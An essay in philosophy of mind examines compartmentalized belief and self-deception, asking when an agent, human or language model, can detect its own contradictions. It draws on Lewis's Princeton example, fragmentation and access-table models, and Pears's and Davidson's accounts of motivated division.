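# Compartmentalized belief and self-deception: when can an agent detect its own contradictions?

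## Beliefs kept apart, and what it takes to notice that they conflict

An agent has compartmentalized beliefs when it relies on one set of beliefs in some situations and on a conflicting set in others. In self-deception, which is closely related, a person acquires or keeps a belief against her evidence because of some motive. Philosophers disagree about whether she must also believe the opposite. In both cases an agent can go a long time without noticing anything wrong, which raises the question of when it could find the conflict unaided. The question applies to people and, more recently, to language models.

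In a well-known example from *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton, New Jersey, ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs cannot all be true, because a street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south differ in direction by at least 50 degrees.

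Lewis wrote only that different parts of his belief system "came into action in different situations". *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) makes this concrete with an invented backstory. When someone asks Egan's Lewis which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train. Wherever he is, he believes the street and the railway are parallel, so he walks at right angles to both to get from one to the other.

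On the street, then, Lewis relied on two beliefs, that the street runs east–west and that the railway is parallel to it. Both could be true in a town where the railway also runs east–west. On the train he relied on a different pair, which could both be true in a town where the street and the railway run north–south. He pointed in the wrong direction in both places, but nothing in either pair of beliefs would have made him stop. Egan stresses how different this is from relying on a single impossible map. Lewis didn't give up, pick directions at random, or start reading about strange geometries, as someone with such a map might.

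The conflict emerges only in reasoning that uses all three beliefs. Suppose a visitor on Nassau Street asks Lewis which way the trains go. He recalls that they go north and that the tracks are parallel to the street, so he concludes that north lies along the street. This contradicts what he has just told the visitor by pointing across the street to show where north is.

Lewis told the story to explain why someone with contradictory beliefs about Princeton doesn't believe everything, even though a contradiction implies every sentence in classical logic. He proposed that a sentence is true according to someone's beliefs only if it is true according to a single fragment of them. Each of his three beliefs met this condition, but their conjunction belonged to no fragment, so he never believed it.

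### Beliefs, contexts and compartments

Philosophers generally use "belief" to mean taking something to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that a believer is typically disposed to act as if the claim were true. At any given moment, a person is thinking of hardly any of her beliefs. Philosophers call the ones she is thinking of *occurrent* and the stored ones *standing* or *dispositional*. Lewis believed that the railway ran north even while he was asleep or strolling down Nassau Street thinking of lunch. So two of a person's beliefs can contradict each other without her ever thinking a contradictory thought.

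Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but the inquiry can proceed without an answer. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) say that readers who want to reserve "belief" for states a thinker endorses on reflection can read "information" instead. The same substitution works for a model whose stored information guides some of its answers and not others. Lewis meant his account to cover data banks and encyclopedias as well as minds.

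A *context* is the situation, question, language, task or role in which an agent draws on its beliefs. Places and times are too coarse to distinguish contexts, because an agent can draw on different beliefs in the same place at the same time. Egan borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a shrewd chess player sits in a common room playing expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice. Different belief states guide his moves and his advice. But a theorist who divides contexts too finely can seem to explain any behaviour by assigning a new set of beliefs to each part of it.

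A *compartment*, also called a "fragment", is a body of beliefs that guides an agent in some contexts and not in others. Compartments can overlap. In Lewis's case, both contained the belief that the street and the railway were parallel. Norby's *Against fragmentation* retells the story with a man called Magellan, but puts the two beliefs about compass direction in one compartment and the belief about parallel streets alone in another. Either division hides the conflict, because no compartment contains all three beliefs.

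Norby's main objection is that appealing to fragments explains nothing. Saying that a belief guides Magellan whenever its fragment is active only means that it guides him whenever it guides him. This objection seems fair against anyone who offers the compartment itself as the explanation. But it is harmless to use "compartment" as a name for a pattern in what an agent says and does, without assuming what produces the pattern.

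### What counts as a contradiction

A *cross-context contradiction* is a conflict between an agent's beliefs in one context and its beliefs in another. For example, when Lewis was on Nassau Street, his beliefs implied that the railway ran east–west, but when he was on the train, he believed that it ran north–south.

Beliefs are *jointly inconsistent* when they cannot all be true, even if every smaller selection from them can be. Any two of Lewis's three beliefs, for example, are consistent with each other. Sommer and Lombrozo used sets of the same kind in their experiments in *Do Whales Have Hair?* Someone may think that whales have no hair, that whales are mammals, and that all mammals have hair. An agent that checked these beliefs two at a time would find no inconsistency.

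Some apparent contradictions turn out not to be real. Sommer and Lombrozo also asked whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs, and whether male ducks are ducks. A person who answers yes, no and yes looks inconsistent, but her beliefs may be consistent, because she may have taken the first question to be about kinds of duck and reinterpreted it when asked about males.

Conflicts between what people say and what they do need separate treatment. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts and reacts as if they were not. On his account, the judgment she makes when she considers the matter does not match her standing dispositions, and she is somewhere between believing and not believing rather than holding two contradictory beliefs. Lewis's words and actions, by contrast,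 agreed within each context. On the street, he would have both said that north lay across the road and pointed that way.

The line between the two kinds of case is not sharp. If a task can be a context, then talking about chess and playing it are two contexts, and Egan's player has conflicting beliefs. Another philosopher might say the player has one half-belief. Which description fits depends largely on whether the way the player plays expresses a separate belief or only a habit.

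### Inside, outside, and the diary

*Detection from inside* means that the agent finds the conflict through its own memory, reasoning and introspection, without an outside record or observer. In an *outside check*, someone or something else compares the agent's answers or behaviour across contexts. A friend who rode the train with Lewis and later walked down Nassau Street with him could notice the conflict just by remembering where he pointed each time and that he took the street and the railway to be parallel. She would need no insight into his mind.

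Suppose Lewis keeps a diary, and on rereading it he finds his note from the train a page away from his note from the street. This is a borderline case, because Lewis compares the beliefs himself but needed the diary to bring them together. It is best to count it with the outside checks, since the diary did what his memory had failed to do. A language model that reads a transcript of its own earlier answers is in much the same position.

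A diary is also only as reliable as the person who keeps it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an official who destroys the records of her illegal activities and forges diary entries to cover them up, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. When investigators arrive a year later, she has forgotten, and her forgeries convince her that she was not involved. She finds no conflict when she rereads the diary, and her beliefs no longer conflict either, because she has lost the true one.

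### Retrieving, comparing, recognising

Detection from inside takes three steps. The agent has to retrieve the conflicting beliefs, compare them, and recognise that they cannot all be true.

People can fail to retrieve even the simplest knowledge. When the power went out during a thunderstorm, a friend of Egan's who had been watching a film went upstairs to check email on the computer. The friend surely knew that computers need electricity, but didn't think of it. Norby cites memory research that explains such lapses by how recently a person last recalled something, how often she has rehearsed it, and whether anything in her surroundings works as a cue. A street sign may cue one of Lewis's beliefs and a railway timetable another.

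To notice that its beliefs conflict, an agent needs *simultaneous access* to them, meaning that they are available at the same moment and for the same piece of reasoning. Recalling one on Monday and the other on Tuesday is not enough. For a jointly inconsistent set of beliefs, every member must be available in this way.

A person can have conflicting beliefs in mind at the same time without comparing them. Lewis might have told a visitor in the same sentence that the street runs east–west and the trains run north, with the belief that the street and the tracks are parallel at the back of his mind, and never have asked how their directions relate. To compare the beliefs, he has to treat them as bearing on the same question.

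He then has to notice that his beliefs conflict, which in his case takes a little geometry. Other sets of beliefs require much longer chains of inference. As the duck example shows, the agent must also make sure it has understood the question the same way throughout, or it will report a conflict that isn't there.

An agent that notices a contradiction still has to resolve it. Egan calls the process of resolving a recognised inconsistency "defragmentation". He remarks that inferring everything from the contradiction would be very bad, while weighing the evidence for each belief and dropping the weaker one seems pretty good. An agent can also fail to find a resolution. Sommer and Lombrozo let participants who left their answers unchanged say that the answers seemed inconsistent but that they did not know what to do about it.

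Lewis's correction of his own beliefs shows that resolving a contradiction can take much more than detecting it. He came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest, so he kept the belief that they were parallel and gave up both compass beliefs. If he had only weighed the compass beliefs against each other, he would have kept one of them. From the contradiction alone, he could have learned only that something was wrong, and he could not have worked out the new direction from his old beliefs. Averaging the two old directions gives a diagonal, but it does not settle which of the two diagonals is right. Lewis writes that his beliefs changed straightaway once the fragmentation was healed. He does not say what healed it, though a glance at a map would have been enough.

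Some people recognise a conflict between their beliefs and leave it unresolved, which is not always foolish. In the preface paradox, an author believes each statement in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. She may know that these beliefs are jointly inconsistent and still have no idea which statement to remove. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, uses the idea of fragmented belief to discuss this case. Lengbeyer (2025), in *Can Compartmentalization Make Sense of an Agent Holding Inconsistent Beliefs?*, starts from a harder case, in which people appear to believe propositions that they know to be highly dubious or even false.

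Four views of why such conflicts stay hidden disagree about where the process of noticing them stops. On the access view, retrieval fails because a mind can store information in a way that makes it available for one purpose but not another. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) develops this view into a formal model. On the motivated-division view, comparison fails because the mind keeps the beliefs apart, and it does so because the agent has a motive for not comparing them. On the deflationary view, no step fails, since a self-deceiver who has handled the evidence in a biased way may have only the one false belief and nothing to compare it with. On the rational self-delusion view, the agent may be able to complete all three steps but does not repair the conflict, because keeping the beliefs apart serves its goals.

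Lewis's mistake fits the access view best, because hardly anyone has a stake in which way a railway runs. That also makes it weak evidence against the motivated-division and deflationary views, which philosophers developed to explain beliefs that people badly want to be true.

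## The access view: contradictions last because the beliefs never meet

Robert Stalnaker gave the access view its classic form in his book *Inquiry* (1984). He proposed that one belief state may explain how a person is disposed to act in one kind of context, while a different belief state explains how she is disposed to act in another. She can be in both states all the time, just as a wooden match is always disposed both to light when struck and to snap under pressure.

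*Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) explains why Stalnaker needed the idea. He represented a belief state as a set of possible worlds, the complete ways things might be that the person has not ruled out. She believes whatever is true in every world in the set. If it is raining in all of them, and in all of them rain means that AC Milan's game is cancelled, then the game is cancelled in all of them. A person with a single belief state would therefore believe everything that follows from her beliefs, including every theorem that follows from the axioms of arithmetic. She also could not have contradictory beliefs, because no possible world makes them all true.

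An agent with two belief states can believe in one state that it is raining, and in the other that rain means the game is cancelled, and never conclude that the game is off. She can also have contradictory beliefs, as long as no single state contains them all.

### One web or several maps

The access view opposes a picture called the web of belief, after a metaphor of W. V. Quine's. Bendaña and Mandelbaum define the web of belief by five claims. A person keeps all her beliefs in one store, and the store contains no duplicates. The whole store bears on any revision she makes. When one belief changes, the others adjust to stay consistent with it. The more adjustments a change would require, the less likely she is to make it.

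If Lewis's beliefs had formed such a web, he could hardly have gone on believing all three of his claims about Princeton. But a defender of the web can allow for lapses, so one overlooked contradiction doesn't refute the view. It is harder to reconcile the view with cases in which a person's use of a belief varies predictably with the situation.

In Egan's example, someone asks Lucille for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, and she hesitates and says she doesn't know. If the question is instead whether the child's name was Gretl, she says yes, of course. Both questions call for the same information, so if Lucille was confident of it all along, she should have answered the first, and if she wasn't, she should have hesitated over the second. Egan attributes the problem to standard models of belief, which treat a person's beliefs as "always on", so that whatever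 guides one of her actions guides them all.

### A table of what is available when

Elga and Rayo compare memory to a telephone directory. In the early 1980s, hackers prized "reverse phone books", which listed entries by number instead of by name. An ordinary phone book contained the same entries, but a hacker who had only a number would have had to read hundreds of pages to find the matching name. Similarly, a person may have information that she can use quickly for one purpose but not for another.

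They describe such a person with an *access table*. Each row pairs a condition, such as a question or a task, with the information immediately available to her in that condition. In one of their examples, an eyewitness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but just as confidently helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard.

| Condition | Information available |
|---|---|
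| Recognising the culprit by sight | The culprit had a thin, bearded face |
| Helping to draw the culprit | The culprit had a fat, beardless face |

This witness is hard to describe without mentioning the conditions. She never hesitates, so she isn't merely unsure about the beard. Saying that she believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't would not distinguish her from another witness Elga and Rayo imagine, who picks beardless men out of line-ups and helps to draw bearded ones. He has the same contradictory beliefs, but at a line-up he would accuse a different man.

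Lewis's table is just as short.

| Condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| On Nassau Street | The street runs east–west, and the railway is parallel to it |
| On the train | The railway runs north–south, and the street is parallel to it |

The contradiction appears only to someone who reads both rows, and Lewis is only ever in one of them.

### Putting probabilities in the table

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, replace the plain statements in the table with probabilities. They want a decision theory for people who can't see every logical consequence at once. In their opening example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem in the next few seconds, but he has accidentally left the answer on a note nearby. It is obviously reasonable for Watson to look at the note. But standard decision theory represents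 his beliefs by a single probability function, which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. On this theory, Watson is already certain of the answer and has nothing to gain by looking.

One might try to repair the theory by letting Watson be unsure of difficult logical truths while requiring him to respect the easy ones. For example, he should be at least as confident that it is sunny as that it is sunny and windy. But no single measure of confidence can satisfy this requirement without also respecting difficult truths. Suppose that A₁ obviously implies A₂, that A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to Aₙ, and let q be Watson's degree of confidence. If he respects every step, then

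q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

and so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), however hard it is to see that A₁ implies Aₙ. Long proofs often consist entirely of easy steps, so anyone who respects all the easy steps must respect the long proofs as well.

Elga and Rayo therefore give Watson one probability function for each condition, and each function obeys the laws of probability. In each condition, Watson should choose the action with the highest expected utility according to that condition's function. A perfectly unified agent is the special case in which the table has only one row. The rule develops Stalnaker's remark that a person's actions may all be rational, each guided by a coherent picture of the world, even if no single picture guides them all. By this standard, Lewis was rational both times he pointed the wrong way.

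The functions for different conditions contain different logical information, depending on what the person is attending to. A sentence is *salient* when it is at the front of her mind. Local coherence is the assumption that someone who understands "and", "or" and "not" must treat these words correctly as they apply to salient sentences, but need not do so for every sentence in the language. This leaves room for doubt about logic because the probabilities concern whether sentences are true, and a person can coherently be unsure how the words in a complicated sentence combine. When her attention moves to new sentences, she gains logical information about them and updates every row of her table on it.

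In another of their examples, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. Before answering, he takes the sentence apart. One part is true exactly when it is sunny, a second exactly when it is windy, and a third exactly when it is not both sunny and windy. Any two of these parts could be true together, but not all three, so Watson turns down the bet.

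Watson's three parts are jointly inconsistent in the same way as Lewis's three beliefs, but Watson's kind of thinking would not have helped Lewis. It spreads information about logic through the table, and Lewis had made no logical mistake in either row. If he had stood on Nassau Street and worked out everything that followed from the beliefs available to him there, he would have concluded that the railway ran east–west. The model has no rule that carries a belief about the railway from one row to another. To use what he believed on the train, Lewis had to get into a condition in which that belief was available.

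### Asking oneself whether one's beliefs conflict

Suppose Lewis, on Nassau Street, asks himself whether his beliefs about Princeton conflict. Asking this puts him in a condition like any other, and he has to answer from the information available in it. If he has only his usual street beliefs to go on, he compares them carefully, finds them consistent and sincerely answers no.

But his answer is no evidence about what he believes on the train. A double could share Lewis's beliefs on the street but also believe on the train that the railway runs east–west. Unlike Lewis's, the double's beliefs would agree across the two contexts. Yet on the street both men would have the same information to draw on, so both would answer no.

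Lewis can't solve this problem by inspecting his access table, because he doesn't have one to inspect. Elga and Rayo think of the table as something a theorist attributes to a person from outside. On the street, Lewis could know what he believes on the train only if he had access there to some information about it, such as a memory of having pointed along the tracks.

Introspection can still help, because a question can also bring new information to mind, as the visitor's question about the trains did for Lewis. A cross-context question reveals a contradiction only if it brings to mind the agent's beliefs from both contexts at once, along with any belief that connects them, and leads the agent to combine them.

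Stalnaker described a simple machine that illustrates the last requirement. One component registers whether a first number is odd or even, and another does the same for a second number. Together, these results determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on this fact without a third component that takes both results as input. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, an article on Stalnaker's theory and its rivals, works through the four possible pairs of inputs. The sum is even when both numbers are even or both are odd, but the original machine gives different outputs in these two cases, and only the machine with the third component gives the same one.

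The model also limits what Lewis can find when his question succeeds. Every row of the table is coherent, so no row can contain all three of his beliefs with high confidence. At most two of them are true in any possible town, so their probabilities in a single row can't add up to more than 2. If Lewis is 90 per cent sure of each belief in the contexts where he relies on it, the three figures add up to 2.7. When all three come up together, his confidence in at least one of them has to fall to two-thirds or lower. But he can still think that north lies along the street and that a minute ago he pointed across it. These two thoughts are consistent, and he can infer from them that he has changed his mind or made a mistake.

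Some questions are much better cues than others. In a crossword example from Elga and Rayo, a woman can't think of a word that ends in MT. If someone asked her whether "dreamt" was an English word ending in MT, she would say yes. The question helps because it contains the answer. A person searching for her own contradictions usually has the same problem as the woman with the crossword, because she doesn't know which beliefs to ask about. It would help Lewis to ask on Nassau Street, "Do I think on the train that north lies along the tracks?" But if he knew enough to ask that, he would already have found most of the conflict.

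### A psychological version

Elga and Rayo leave open what produces the pattern in an access table, so two creatures with completely different minds could have the same table. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, by contrast, argue that human memory is divided into separate data structures, or fragments, which people can access independently and normally update one at a time. On their account, holding a belief and its negation triggers revision if both are in the same fragment, but need not if they are in different ones.

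Their account and the web of belief lead to opposite predictions.

| | Web of belief | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Information that contradicts an old belief | The person removes the conflict, apart from lapses | The person is very likely to store both |
| A change of context that has nothing to do with the task | It does not usually affect what she recalls | It can change what she recalls and how she responds |
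| Beliefs that are hardest to give up | Logical and mathematical ones, because giving them up would change so many others | Those she identifies with, such as the belief that she is a good person, because she has many copies of them |

The last prediction depends on the further claim that a person may store the same belief in several fragments. This would make contradictions hard to remove even after she had found them. She might notice a conflict, correct the belief in the fragment she was using, and return to her old view when she began using another. In Elga and Rayo's model, by contrast, Watson's discovery about the bet is added to every row of his table at once. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, objects that this is extremely demanding, and that Watson needs the discovery only in the row he is using when he turns down the bet. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's picture of piecemeal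 updating seems closer to how people learn.

As evidence, Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite experiments on conditioning. A dog learns in one place that food follows the sound of a bell. The experimenter then rings the bell repeatedly in another place, without giving food, until the dog stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first place, it salivates at the bell again without any new training. Psychologists call this *renewal* and have found it in humans as well as dogs. In one experiment it occurred even after 160 trials without the reward. On the fragmentation account, the later training left the original association untouched because the fragment containing it was inactive at the time.

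Renewal is good evidence that context affects which learned information an animal uses, but weaker evidence that the animal holds contradictory beliefs. The bell was followed by food in one place and not in the other, so a dog that expects food only in the first place is correct. Its expectations would contradict each other only if it took them to apply everywhere.

Experimenters can reduce a person's implicit biases, but the biased associations tend to return after a short delay. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the intervention changes only the copy of the association in the active fragment, and that a later test draws on copies in other fragments. That would explain why the associations return, but they would also return if there were only one copy and the intervention suppressed it for a few hours.

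They admit that they have no idea how to tell whether someone fails to use information because it is in a separate store or because she searches a single store badly. This makes little difference for their purposes. It also makes little difference in Lewis's case, because either way he lacks the belief about the trains on Nassau Street and the right cue could bring it back.

### Whether compartments explain anything

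Besides his charge of triviality, Norby argues that compartments don't match any division that psychologists have found in the mind. He imagines someone who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may remind her of what she knows about octopuses without reminding her of what she thinks about spiders. Yet according to the psychologists he cites, a single memory system handles knowledge of animals, so a boundary between these beliefs would have to divide that system. Norby concludes that once researchers know which cues bring up which beliefs, they can predict what a person will do without mentioning compartments.

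Defenders of the access view have a good reply to Norby if beliefs come and go in groups. Lewis's beliefs on the street lead him to point across it to indicate north, to say that the trains run east–west, and to expect the sun to set at one end of the street. His access table predicts that all these responses will change together when he boards the train. A list of cues for separate beliefs gives no reason to expect this. Experiments would have to show whether people's beliefs do change in groups. If they mostly don't, Norby is right that the compartments add nothing to the explanation.

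The access view would still hold even then, because it requires only that the conflicting beliefs fail to come to mind together, as in Norby's octopus example. His argument counts against compartments as parts of the mind, but much less against the claim that contradictions last because of this failure.

Norby also objects that acting as if something were true in some contexts isn't enough for believing it. Suppose someone says the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with the description to keep the conversation moving. In that context you act as if the tooth were gold, but it would be plainly wrong to say you believe it is.

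Elga and Rayo can answer this because they hold that a person believes something only if her table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily expect from someone with that belief. Having it available in some row is not enough. You would not tell the police to look for a gold tooth, so you don't meet this standard. They also have an independent reason for the standard. In the crossword condition, the woman's probability function gives a low probability to the claim that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling, and therefore a high probability to its negation. But she doesn't believe the negation, because the word just hasn't occurred to her. So two rows can disagree without the person having contradictory beliefs, and we have to look at what she would say and do to find out whether her beliefs are contradictory.

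This answer has a drawback. Lewis acts on each of his compass beliefs in some contexts and against it in others, so it may be a matter of degree whether he acts on it often enough to count as believing it. If so, whether he contradicts himself is also a matter of degree.

### Drawing compartments to fit

Access tables can also divide contexts too finely. Egan points out that some way of pairing information with situations will always match a person's behaviour. There are even more ways if her values can also vary from row to row, as Elga and Rayo suggest they might. For example, Lewis might have believed all along that both the street and the railway ran north–south, and pointed across the street because he enjoyed misleading pedestrians.

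Elga and Rayo reply that a good table has enough rows to account for as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but few enough to describe that behaviour systematically. Fitting a curve to data involves the same trade-off, since a curve that wiggles through every point fits perfectly but predicts new points poorly. Elga and Rayo do not say exactly where the balance lies, and two reasonable theorists could draw different tables for the same person.

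The best safeguard is to settle the table's rows before looking at the behaviour they are meant to explain. A table based on one line-up and one sketching session predicts that the eyewitness will pick a bearded man from the next line-up and leave the beard out of the next sketch. The table is wrong if she does neither.

### Contradictions inside a single compartment

Bjerring and Tang raise a more serious objection. They grant that people's beliefs are divided into compartments and ask what happens within each one. Suppose one compartment contains the premises of an argument and the rules of inference needed to reach its conclusion. In Stalnaker's theory, the compartment is a set of possible worlds, and everything that follows from the premises is true in all those worlds. So the person already believes the conclusion in that compartment, however long the proof. Dividing her beliefs prevents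 logical omniscience overall, but not within each compartment.

This means that a compartment can never contain a contradiction the person has overlooked. If she has all the conflicting premises in one compartment and knows the rules that lead to the contradiction, no possible world fits her beliefs. On this theory, every overlooked contradiction must therefore be between beliefs in different compartments.

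That is plausible for Lewis but much less so for the logician Gottlob Frege, whose mathematical system turned out to be inconsistent. Elga and Rayo say that Frege had each obvious consequence of his axioms available in some condition, but that no condition gave him all of them until Bertrand Russell pointed out the fatal one in a 1902 letter. But Frege could surely think about a few axioms at once. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes the philosopher Zeynep Soysal's similar point that a chess player can have the rules and the position of every piece in one belief state and still fail to find the winning move.

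A defender of the access view could divide beliefs so finely that even two simple premises and a rule never share a compartment. Bjerring and Tang reply that we would then have no reason to expect people to draw even the most obvious conclusions, which they plainly do.

Elga and Rayo's better defence appeals to attention. They prove that a person can be coherent about the sentences she is attending to without being coherent about all sentences. Someone thinking about "it is sunny" and "it is windy" need not be thinking about the endless longer sentences that contain them. Bjerring and Tang reply that a first-year logic student knows rules that apply to all sentences, including the longer ones. If her compartment contains such a rule and the fact that the relevant sentences are instances of it, every further step follows automatically.

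Elga and Rayo could answer this objection by treating knowledge of a rule as the ability to apply it case by case, which is a natural way to describe most people's reasoning. But Bjerring and Tang consider a proposal of this kind and point out that the student may also have the general information, and it is hard to see why she couldn't. The objection therefore seems to succeed against the claim that divided beliefs explain every failure to draw a conclusion.

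Local coherence is also more demanding than it sounds. In an example that Elga and Rayo credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player is attending to two sentences about a card dealt from a standard deck, that it is an ace and that it is a heart. If she gives these their correct probabilities of 4/52 and 13/52, and gives 1/52 to the ace of hearts, local coherence requires her to give exactly 16/52 to the card's being an ace or a heart. Many sensible players would not have worked this out. Elga and Rayo accept that a realistic version of the model would need a messier standard of what is obvious.

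*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* offers an explanation that doesn't require divided beliefs. It describes a machine that tests whether one formula implies another. The machine can detect that A implies B and that B implies C, yet fail to detect that A implies C. Its limits come from how it processes the formulas, so keeping them all in one place would not remove those limits. An agent like this could have all its conflicting beliefs available at once and still miss the contradiction. Frege's case looks more like this than like Lewis's, because Frege had written down the axioms himself but missed the consequence that Russell pointed out.

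## The motivated-division view: the mind separates beliefs so as not to see the conflict

Lewis had no reason to avoid finding out that his beliefs about Princeton conflicted, and a passing question about the trains could have revealed it. Other people seem to avoid such questions. In *When three is one*, a review of the philosopher David Pears's *Motivated Irrationality* (1984), Seabright imagines a man who systematically ignores evidence that his lover is deceiving him. He ignores exactly the evidence that matters, so some part of him seems to know what it would show. On the motivated-division view, he does know, and his mind keeps that belief apart from the comforting one because seeing them together would hurt.

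### Two puzzles about deceiving oneself

When one person deceives another, the deceiver knows that something is false and deliberately gets the victim to believe it. The philosopher Raphael Demos applied this model to self-deception in 1960. *Philosophical Problems and Paradoxes in the Concept of Self-Deception* (Bak, 1987) quotes Demos's description of the self-deceiver as someone who lies to himself and so believes p and not-p at the same time.

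The model raises two puzzles. The static paradox is how the self-deceiver can end up believing both p and not-p. The dynamic paradox is how he can get into that state when he, as the victim, knows all about the plan to deceive him.

Donald Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, approaches the static paradox through a man who believes that he is bald and also believes that he is not. If B stands for "he believes that" and p for "he is bald", the man's state is

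B(p) and B(not-p).

Like Lewis, the man believes two things, that he is bald (p) and that he is not (not-p), without believing their conjunction. Davidson rejects combining them into B(p and not-p), because he thinks nothing a person said or did could be good enough grounds for attributing such an obviously contradictory belief to him. He also rejects inferring from B(not-p) that the man doesn't believe p, because we would then contradict ourselves by saying that the man both does and does not believe he is bald. We still need to explain why the man never puts the two beliefs together, although they answer the same simple question.

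The dynamic paradox is harder to resolve if self-deception is literally lying to oneself. According to Davidson, a liar must intend to represent himself as believing something he doesn't, and to hide this intention from his hearer. To lie to himself, he would have to act on an intention while also intending not to recognise it. Davidson concludes that nobody can do this. But people can deceive themselves less directly. A balding man can choose mirrors and lighting that make his hair look thicker, and this plan can work even if he is aware of it.

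Some plans to deceive oneself can succeed even if one remembers them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an atheist who sets out to believe in God because believing seems the best bet in case God exists. He relies on the tendency to believe what one practises. He may later remember the whole plan and conclude that God's grace led him to the truth by an odd route.

By that time, however, the atheist has lost his old belief, so he never contradicts himself. The same is true of the official who forged her own diary. In many other cases, a belief has no time to fade. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a philosopher still thinks her article is very good while reading accurate criticisms of it in a rejection letter. If she also believes the criticisms, she holds both beliefs at the same time, and something has to keep them apart.

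### Freud's censor and Pears's subsystem

Sigmund Freud held that one part of the mind hides things from another. Cavell (1998), in *Beside One's Self*, describes two versions of this view. Freud first divided the mind into consciousness and an unconscious that consisted mainly of repressed material, with a "censor" more or less on the conscious side. One side knew the truth but didn't want to, and the other was ignorant of it. He later realised that people are usually unaware of repressing anything, so whatever does the repressing must be largely unconscious too. In 1923 he divided the mind into the id, the ego and the super-ego, a division that cuts across the one between conscious and unconscious. In this version, the ego reconciles conflicting beliefs and desires, sometimes by repressing one of them.

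Pears kept the idea of a part that deceives, and he treated it as a separate centre of agency within the person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* notes that he was sometimes willing to credit a subsystem with at least the beginnings of agency. In Seabright's example, such a subsystem would contain the belief that the lover is deceitful, aim to spare the man pain, and turn his attention elsewhere whenever the evidence came up. This deals with both puzzles, because the man's contradictory beliefs are in different systems and the system that plans the deception is not the one deceived.

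In *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, Baghramian and Nicholson distinguish this strong kind of division from a milder kind that separates only the conflicting beliefs. Davidson's account is of the milder kind. As an extreme example of the strong kind, they quote the philosopher John King-Farlow, who compared a person to a large, loose committee whose members question, warn and deceive one another.

### Davidson's boundary

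Davidson's main example is Carlos, who is about to take a driving test. He has failed it twice and his instructor has been discouraging, but he knows the examiner and trusts in his own charm. He realises that the evidence as a whole points to failure, which is painful to think about. Believing that he will pass would be less painful, so he has a motive to form that belief. He looks for encouraging evidence, or just dwells on what he has and pushes the rest into the background, and in the end he believes that he will pass.

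Davidson adds that Carlos must remain aware that his evidence favours failure, because this awareness drives his efforts to cheer himself up. This distinguishes him from a man who cheers himself up and forgets his worries. In the strongest cases, the belief that he will fail both causes and sustains the belief that he will pass. Reality and his own memory constantly threaten the comforting belief, so it would not last without a motive that continued to support it.

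Davidson disagrees with Pears on this point. Pears's self-deceiver hides from himself how he came by his new belief and, in Davidson's words, ends up in a "pleasantly consistent frame of mind". Davidson agrees that this often happens, but says there may be no moment at which such a person is irrational. He wants to explain how someone can hold conflicting beliefs at the same time. He also acknowledges that the disagreement may be partly about which cases to call self-deception.

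Davidson explains how believing one thing could make someone believe the opposite by distinguishing causes from reasons. Suppose a young man believes he has shapely calves only because he wishes he had. The wish causes the belief, but it isn't evidence about his calves. Between two people, it is normal for one mental state to cause another without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, and you come in to see the flower, my desire has caused your action, but it wasn't your reason for coming in, and you may not have known about it. Davidson thinks something similar happens within one mind, and that we can make sense of it only if the mind has parts that are to some degree independent.

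In Carlos's case, the boundary shuts out a principle of reasoning. He normally follows the requirement of total evidence, which is to accept whichever hypothesis all one's evidence best supports. His wish to avoid the painful conclusion causes him to suspend this requirement when he considers whether he will pass the test. Davidson thinks this is the irrational step, because wanting to avoid a conclusion is no reason to think the requirement is wrong. When the motive is an outright belief that he will fail, the boundary shuts out that belief too, but the belief continues to have effects.

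This also suggests an answer to the dynamic paradox. Carlos may clearly remember that he went looking for good news to calm his nerves. Ordinarily that memory would make him discount the good news, but it doesn't have that effect while he isn't applying the requirement of total evidence.

The two compartments overlap heavily. Carlos's beliefs about passing and failing both depend on what he knows about cars, examiners and licences; otherwise they would not be about the same test. Davidson also has reason to keep the divisions modest, because he holds that we can identify a person's beliefs only if we find most of them consistent. He admits that this principle is in tension with any division of the mind, but says that it is a matter of degree. We can understand a man who is inconsistent about one driving test, but we could not tell what he believed if he were inconsistent about everything.

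### What Carlos could notice

Davidson sees no obvious reason why either compartment must be unconscious. Carlos may think about his past failures over breakfast and about his charm on the way to the test centre. But he can't survey both compartments at once without erasing the boundary between them, which would destroy one of the beliefs. So, like Lewis, he could at best work out afterwards that something had gone wrong.

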